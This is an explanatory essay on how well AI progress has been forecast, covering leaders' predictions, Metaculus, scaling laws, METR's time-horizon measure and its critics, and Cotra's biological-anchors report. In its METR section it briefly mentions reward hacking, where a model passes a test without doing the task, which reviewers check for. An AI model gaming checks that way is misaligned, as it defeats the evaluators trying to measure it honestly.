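*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, gives a less favourable picture. It scores 12 forecasts about 2025 that various people made from 2023 onwards. Nine expected more than happened, one expected less, one was partly right, and one, from the sceptic Gary Marcus, was correct. It warns that this is a convenience sample and that people who make striking near-term forecasts tend to expect rapid progress. Todd reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an overlapping period, mainly because the two assessments score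 different people on different targets.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The collection marks this false as of September 2025. But Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the company's merged code that May. If Amodei meant companies like his own, his forecast was too early by somewhat more than eight months, and Todd's rule works fairly well. If he meant all the world's code, one company's figure is little evidence of how close he was. The collection rejects the forecast mainly because the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it does.

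Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and without a definition of AGI it may never be possible. In 2025, OpenAI made a more specific forecast that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, AI made a significant discovery more than a year earlier than OpenAI expected, so this forecast alone would suggest that company leaders underestimate their own products.

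Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. That was wrong, although AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge precisely. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, by which he meant AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". His date had moved back by a year, and no such system exists in October 2026. Demis Hassabis's forecasts have been more consistent. He put AGI three to five years away in 2025 and two to three years away in October 2026, both of which point to roughly 2028 to 2030.

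Todd's rule allows so much delay on longer forecasts that meeting it can't show that leaders forecast well. If "six months" can mean up to 18 months, then "next year" can mean up to three years, and Musk's 2024 forecast would remain open until 2027. Amodei said in 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was quite likely within two to three years. Tripling that would move the deadline to as late as 2034.

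Marking forecasts only as right or wrong also hides how close they came. One person in the collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but if the Navier–Stokes proof holds, a different OpenAI model solved one about nine months later, decades before AI Impacts' median researcher expected it. The person's forecast would then be much closer than the median researcher's.

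Leaders' forecasts look best on narrow tasks that computers can check, such as mathematics and code, and worst on general intelligence and jobs. Leaders also see results early. One participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. But leaders also have reasons to announce early dates, since they need investors and staff. Murphy and colleagues found that the leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the experts they surveyed disagreed. On average, those experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, the one closest to what some of the leaders had described, and a 28% chance to a scenario in which AI barely improved.

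### Why skilled forecasters fell short

Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of participants in a given year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The questions were mainly geopolitical. For such questions, it usually helps to start by assuming that things will stay as they are, because in a given year most governments don't fall and most potential wars don't start. The no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament for this reason, but it was close to the worst rule for forecasting a benchmark that AI had barely begun to solve.

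The superforecasters' first MATH forecasts in 2022 show this habit, though they may also reflect a lack of information. They were 95% sure that the score in 2024 would stay below 55%, but had not taken into account Minerva, which reached 50% around the time they were answering. Their final forecasts that autumn were higher, and by then at least some of the superforecasters had read about the errors in Steinhardt's contest. The AI experts' first forecasts were higher than the superforecasters', perhaps only because the experts had heard about Minerva in time.

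Another cause is the shape of the growth. Todd says he did not fully appreciate how steady progress works on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles every six months and has just gone from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will predict 12% after two more years, while one who expects it to keep doubling will predict 64%. At first the two forecasts are close, and neither looks unreasonable.

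A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so it helps to track the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. On FrontierMath, the odds roughly doubled during 2025, as the top score rose from the 24% that OpenAI had reported for o3 to 40.7%. Over the next nine months, they rose by a factor of more than 20. Someone who understood exponential growth and extended the 2025 trend would have expected a score of about 60% by the end of 2026, which is far too low. Part of the jump may come from corrections to the problems, and OpenAI's 24% may not be comparable with later scores. But progress on this test was not steady, so misunderstanding exponential growth explains only some of the forecasting error.

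Todd also attributes his early misses to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the faster pace continued.

### Metaculus's receding date

The Metaculus crowd did well on MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's comparison, but its predicted date for general AI moved later while AI was beating benchmark forecasts. In mid-2025 its median date for "weakly general" AI was 2 May 2027. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed 23 August 2028, nearly 16 months later. The median for the stricter question about general AI was October 2032.

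Some delay in the forecast date should happen automatically, because a forecaster who gives AI the same chance of arriving every year always has a median date the same number of years away. In mid-2025 the crowd expected to wait a little under two years, and in July 2026 a little over two. On this account, it is surprising that rapid progress on benchmarks did not move the date earlier.

The question's wording is a likely reason. One system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on the last test to be passed. If each test had an 80% chance of being passed by some date, independently of the others, the chance that all four had been passed would be only 41%. Better mathematics scores don't help a system play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Someone also has to run that test, and a 1984 video game has little commercial value. The crowd may have expected capable systems soon but doubted that anyone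 would soon show one passing all four tests.

The crowd may also have changed its mind about what benchmarks mean. When AI scored far higher on tests and the economy looked much the same, some forecasters could reasonably have concluded that the tests measured less than they had thought. Someone who believes this can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to be far away. Epoch AI describes a standing disagreement about what benchmarks mean between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

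In the survey on 2025, participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The year's benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's date for human-level AI.

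## Can the pace be read off a trend line?

In the 2022 tournament, individual participants forecast no better than a rule that continued the current trend. A forecaster can apply such a rule to AI without knowing why AI is improving, but it requires a trend that lasts for years. Few AI tests provide one, because systems soon answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities they can track for longer. The prediction error of language models was an early one that followed a regular pattern.

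### What scaling laws can forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Its error on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so it loses little if it gave that word 90% and a lot if it gave it 1%. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and found that the average error fell smoothly as they used more computing power. The relationship, known as a scaling law, is roughly

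error = a × C^(−0.05)

where C is the computation that training takes and a is a constant that researchers estimate from small models. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model with an error of 2.0 typically gives the correct word a probability of about 14%. With ten times the computation, the error falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to about 17%.

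These gains look small, but they continued at the predicted rate as computation grew more than a million-fold. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance, including its prediction error, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

The formula holds only while developers keep training models in the same way. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. With the same amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more text made smaller errors, so the earlier curve had predicted larger errors than developers could achieve.

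Abilities are much harder to forecast this way. Researchers can't work out from an error of 1.78 whether a model can add two numbers or repair a program. They learn which abilities go with that error only after they have built and tested a model that has it, which is too late for a forecast. The formula also leaves out much of what has improved AI since 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length and letting them use more computation while they answer.

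### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On some tasks, small models did no better than chance, while models beyond a certain size did far better. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, while the largest got most of them. If abilities appear this way, forecasters can't predict them from a smooth curve of prediction error.

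A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that scoring rules caused most of these jumps. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per digit it gets 11% of answers right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. The model improves steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero for a long time and then leaps. In one large collection of tests, more than nine in ten of the sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When Schaeffer's team scored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, its performance improved gradually.

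This explains many of the jumps but gives forecasters limited help in predicting them. People who want a ten-digit sum want every digit to be right, so the jump still matters to them. To predict it, a forecaster has to know beforehand which smaller steps make up the task, measure a model's reliability at each, and work out how reliable it needs to be. That is easy for addition, but nobody has a list of the steps involved in running a research project.

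The dispute is part of a wider problem, which the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) describes. One degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, but nobody has a scale of AI ability on which one unit always means the same improvement. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability. Whether progress looks steady, sudden or exponential therefore depends partly on what someone chooses to plot.

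### How METR measures a time horizon

METR plotted human working time because no single test is both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks and put them all on one scale by how long they take a person, from one second to most of a day.

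METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. For some tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

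The AI system then makes six separate attempts at each of the same tasks, with software that lets it use tools. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking, which means passing the test without doing the task.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. We can write it as

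chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply the curve falls and h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the formula gives one half. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The system then has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at a fixed interval. For models from early 2019 to March 2025, this exponential trend fitted far better than a straight line through the raw horizons, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend because growth has not slowed. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes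 in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours, not to how long the system works on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't succeed half the time at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had varying results on the rest.

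### From one hour to twelve

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A forecaster predicting the longest horizon a year later could use a doubling time of about seven months, which fitted the whole period since 2019, or about four months, which fitted the models released since the start of 2024.

- Doubling every seven months: 60 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours
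- Doubling every four months: 60 × 2^(12/4) = 480 minutes, or 8 hours

In February 2026 METR announced a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered it to about 12 hours in March after correcting an error in its calculations. The corrected figure is still more than either. A rise from one hour to 12 in a year means the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months.

But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean doubling every five months, and the high end every two months. The four-month forecast of eight hours is inside the interval, so this result doesn't refute it, but the seven-month forecast of 3.3 hours is below the interval.

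The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that, according to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing one task might have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to about eight or 20 hours. Where scores on an ordinary benchmark would bunch together near the maximum, METR's estimate loses its upper limit.

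An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. Forecasts that use the seven-month and four-month doubling times differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 14 after three. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs, misjudging the trend was also the main source of long-range error, and those forecasts usually drew on a longer record than AI forecasts do.

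### Which part of the trend to extend

Epoch AI's benchmark index shows how hard it is to recognise a new trend as it begins. Ordinary benchmarks can't reveal long-run trends, because a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins many benchmarks on one scale. This works because different models have taken some of the same tests. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test shows how the easy and hard tests compare.

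A model of this kind gives each AI system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer rises with a(θ − b), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The units are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In January 2026 the index combined 37 benchmarks, and its top score was 154 and had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year, according to Planned Obsolescence.

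Growth sped up in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted later results, then added another data point and repeated the test, so that each forecast used only the data available at the time. They judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

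Three of the measures had accelerated: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. For each, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The second line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts and without outside tools, which companies had not been training them to do. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which lets companies train models by trial and error. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could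 easily have missed a change.

A forecaster at the end of 2024 had very few reasoning models to go on. One strong new model could be a single jump, after which the old pace would resume, or the first point on a steeper line. Both explanations fit the data but soon led to very different forecasts. Todd responded to this uncertainty with halfway forecasts, which proved too low.

Anthropic tracks its own models on a similar index and includes models it has not released. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with one jump in 2026, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also finds Anthropic's models are improving faster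 than they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. She soon found her forecast too cautious.

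Her forecast started to look too low five weeks later, when METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6. By then METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, on which Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours and 20 minutes. The longest measured horizon had more than doubled in 2.5 months, and ten months of the year remained. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on 5 March that she no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

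She did not take the figure of 12 hours literally, but the results behind it impressed her. METR estimated that 19 tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four every time.

Cotra started from a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year, which gave 20 hours, and raised this a little in case progress had sped up. In her post, she calculates what other doubling times would have given from a starting horizon of five hours.

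| Period used to estimate the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to early 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Her median was much closer to the slowest of these trends than to either of the faster ones. She concluded that she would probably have done better to extend the previous year's trend than the previous seven years'. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that their forecasts improved with more years of data. Old data remained useful to them because their technologies mostly kept to a similar pace, but it misleads after the pace changes. A forecaster who uses only the latest year, however, will sometimes mistake a chance run of fast progress for a new trend, and Cotra's conclusion comes from a single case in which the faster trend continued.

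Her forecast for Epoch AI's index did not match her forecast for the time horizon. She expected the index to rise from 154 to 169 in 2026, almost exactly its recent pace. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR finds that the 50% horizon follows a very similar trend, so 15 points should mean about three doublings, from just under five hours to nearly 39. Applying the rule in January would have revealed the mismatch.

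The 24-hour forecast may be impossible to score exactly. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. According to Naam, Todd later used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that estimate refers to 50% success, AI passed Cotra's median well before the end of the year. But Todd converted one scale into another to get it, and nobody has tested those models on enough tasks of that length.

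### Objections to the chart

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because a program can score all of them, none involves working with anyone else, and few penalize a single mistake. When METR's researchers ranked the original tasks by how messy they were, no model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks a strong case exists for making that the headline result.

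METR accepts most of these facts. It warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, and that its horizons are closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do than to what an experienced employee could. Its researchers have found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. According to Naam, the 80% horizon is measured in minutes on work that OpenAI's and Google's own staff give to AI. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what readers should infer from the chart, and many have inferred more than METR claims.

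Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. In the original suite, 97 of the 170 tasks came from a collection called HCAST. He traced 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from it. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and 10 were public without their solutions. If newer models have memorised more of these answers than older ones, the line is too steep. METR doesn't reply to this directly on its own page. It requires companies not to keep data from its private tasks, but this can't protect tasks that were already public.

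Witkin's most serious complaint concerns the timings of human workers. METR recruited most of them through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more. He also reports that METR offered bonuses, which weaken the incentive to work slowly. On a task that takes ten hours on average, a worker earning $50 an hour would get a $250 bonus for succeeding and another $500 for being the fastest, equal to the pay for ten extra hours. But a worker with no hope of being fastest still has a reason to take longer.

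Errors in the human times affect the estimated pace of progress less than the estimated horizons. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon falls from 60 minutes to 26 and Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about five. Both shrink by the same factor, so the growth between them is still twelvefold and the doubling time does not change.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between workers shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

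The reanalysis could not rule out errors that grow with the length of the task, which could make the estimated doubling time wrong. Such errors could arise if, for example, METR gave its hardest tasks to its best workers. If the one-hour horizon is right but the 12-hour one is too long by a factor of 2.3, the horizon doubled every five months instead of every 3.3. Errors of this kind are plausible because METR had measured human times for only five of its 19 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

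Other critics doubt that human time measures difficulty for a machine at all. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises METR's care in building its problems but calls the premise flawed. GPT-5's results partly support him. It always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, but if human time fully captured difficulty, it would have had a similar chance on each.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 systems to measure how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of this time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found this roughly true for most lengths, but between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold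 increases.

If Fithian is right, progress has sped up more sharply than METR's line suggests. Lee gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so the horizon doubled about every six months across the easy stretch. From o1 to Opus 4.6, across the harder stretch, it doubled about every three and a half months. Fithian's correction would mean that ability grew less in the first period than METR's line suggests.

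### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so adding a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 for each person timed. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

The horizon is also harder to interpret for long tasks, because many of them can be divided. Counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could each read a few pages and finish in minutes. METR avoids such tasks and would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that single tasks become harder to distinguish from collections of smaller ones as they get longer. Debugging one failing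 test is a single piece of work, but a team would divide most year-long software projects into parts. If AI systems can divide projects as well as people do, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage far larger ones, and the horizon measured by one person's working time would rise sharply. She expects this to work only partly, because splitting a six-month project into parts that people can do without seeing the whole might itself take two months.

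METR published its next update on 20 November 2026, adding tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

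AI did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Yet they rated models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". These judgements seem to conflict, unless the researchers were judging two different things. Models also fell short of human performance when they graded philosophical arguments.

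Both of these tasks resemble parts of AI research itself, where success is often slow to confirm and hard to define. Companies find it harder to train models on such work by trial and error, which would explain why progress there lags behind coding and mathematics. The lag may be temporary if skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over, but METR's evidence can't yet show whether it is. Two ratings a year apart show a direction but not a doubling time, and the steps between ratings may not be equal. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

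## Can the computing power AI needs give a date for its arrival?

METR's chart shows how quickly AI systems are moving on to longer tasks, but forecasting a date for human-level AI also requires an end point, such as how long a task a system must manage to count as human-level. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts for 2026 were too cautious, had tried to supply an end point in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which estimated how much computing power developers would need to train a "transformative model" and when they could afford it. A model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A change that large would probably require a system about as capable as a person. People call the report "biological anchors" because its estimates come from comparisons with brains and evolution.

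She focused on computing power partly because people can count it, whereas data and ideas have no standard unit. Epoch AI adds in a guide to the report that many methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them.

### Six comparisons with nature

The estimates start from the speed of the brain, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is roughly equivalent to one arithmetic operation, so the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A review by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra assumed that engineers would need ten times as many operations as the brain and settled on 10^16.

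A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17 operations a second, which was fast enough to run a brain-sized system. Training one takes far more computation, because developers have to adjust it over a huge number of examples. Cotra used six methods to estimate how much computation training would take, all assuming the AI techniques of 2020.

Three of the estimates are based on a neural network as large as the brain, with about 10^15 adjustable connections, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need, but the answer depends on the "effective horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. A gambler sees the result of pulling a slot machine's lever at once, while the founder of a company may wait ten years for a result. Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she used three ranges,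 with upper limits of about 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years of experience.

The fourth estimate assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in a billion seconds of life. Cotra raised this figure to 10^28 because training GPT-3 had already used about a tenth of 10^24 operations, and because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The fifth estimate counts the operations of every nervous system since the first neurons evolved, assuming that the average animal was a nematode, a tiny worm, and comes to 10^41. The last estimate assumes a network with as many adjustable connections as the human genome has bytes, and comes to about 10^33.

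Cotra gave these estimates a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

### From operations to years

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought up to a million times more computation. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

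The first two trends determine how much computation developers can buy. Multiplying that by the gains from better algorithms gives effective compute. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait is

years = log(needed ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations. If a transformative model needs 10^35, which is near the middle of Cotra's weighted range, it would take 10^12 times as many.

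- Growth of 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years, or 2042
- Growth of 10 times a year: 12 ÷ 1 = 12 years, or 2032

The table applies the same formula to the middle value of each of Cotra's estimates.

| Comparison | Operations needed | Weight | Arrival at 3.6 times a year | Arrival at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15–20% | 2036 | 2029 |
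| Human genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15–20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2038 |

(Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, and Alexander gives the reverse.)

Estimates of the computing power AI needs differ by a factor of 10^13, but if computing power grows tenfold a year, the dates they imply all fall within 13 years of one another. An error in the growth rate can matter more than a large error about how much computing the brain does. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than someone thinks, the date is three to five years later. Changing the growth rate from 3.6-fold to tenfold a year makes the date for reaching 10^35 operations about ten years earlier.

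Cotra's own model allowed growth to slow and gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Multiplied together, her assumptions for the years after 2025 give growth of only about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the formula gives 31 years to close the same gap and a date of 2051, one year before her median.

### What the report card found

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth assumed in a later version of Cotra's model with measurements by Epoch AI. Alexander used the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) to reassess the original report.

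| Input | What the models assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing power | Rapid growth | Close to the forecast |
| Price of computing power | Steady decline | Close to the forecast |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Added to growth |
| Algorithms | 1.3 times better each year | 3 times better each year |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times more each year | 10.7 times more each year |

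By these figures, the error about algorithms accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. If Cotra had corrected only that number, effective compute would have grown about eightfold a year, and the wait for 10^35 operations would have fallen from 22 years to 13.

The forecast may have been lower than 3.6 times a year. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the growth in physical computing power that Epoch AI measured. Crox puts the original assumption at about 2.5 and the actual growth at about 12, which would make the forecast's error larger.

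Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because many researchers had been working directly on image recognition, while nobody could yet work directly on a transformative model. That assumption made her error worse, but most of the error came from the paper's figure. Halving every 16 months is an improvement by a factor of about 1.7 a year, far below three.

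Later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already made the easy improvements on simple tasks, but had more left to find on hard ones. Recent estimates for language models are close to Epoch AI's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, which imply that the computation needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months. One is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

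Cotra had told readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this in a critique, as a minor example of how an elaborate model can depend on a few rough guesses. He mainly criticized the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which held up.

Readers were unlikely to notice how much the forecast depended on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress, so its forecast was probably too confident. When Alexander tested the model in 2022, he assumed faster progress in algorithms, but he also slowed the fall in prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth and changed the weights. The faster algorithms made the date earlier while several of the other changes made it later,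 so the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Alexander concluded that the changes didn't do much, but by combining them he had hidden how sensitive the model was to each.

### Has the forecast failed?

It will be decades before anyone can check the 2052 median against what happens. Alexander rejects it because informed opinion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but that only compares one forecast with others. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The growth forecasts, however, can already be checked against outcomes, and the one for algorithms was badly wrong.

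Alexander thinks the structure of the model has done much better. AI improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and researchers have been able to express the gains from better methods as a multiple of computing power. He also finds that using only the most plausible comparison, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Cotra's weighting may have worked as she intended, or her high and low guesses may have happened to cancel out.

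Less convincingly, he also uses METR's results to judge which horizon is right. METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience a system needs before its trainers can tell whether a change helped. A system might learn to do long tasks from feedback on short ones, so the two horizons could differ by a large factor.

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include the speed-up that comes from using AI in AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson also estimated it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

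Crox found that putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model moved its date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. He reached 2030 only after also reducing the computing power required, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, so Alexander overstates the effect of the new figures when he writes that they give AGI in 2030. Growth may not continue at the recent rate. Crox assumed that it would gradually slow, because he expected that after about 2030 leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the data centres for their next systems.

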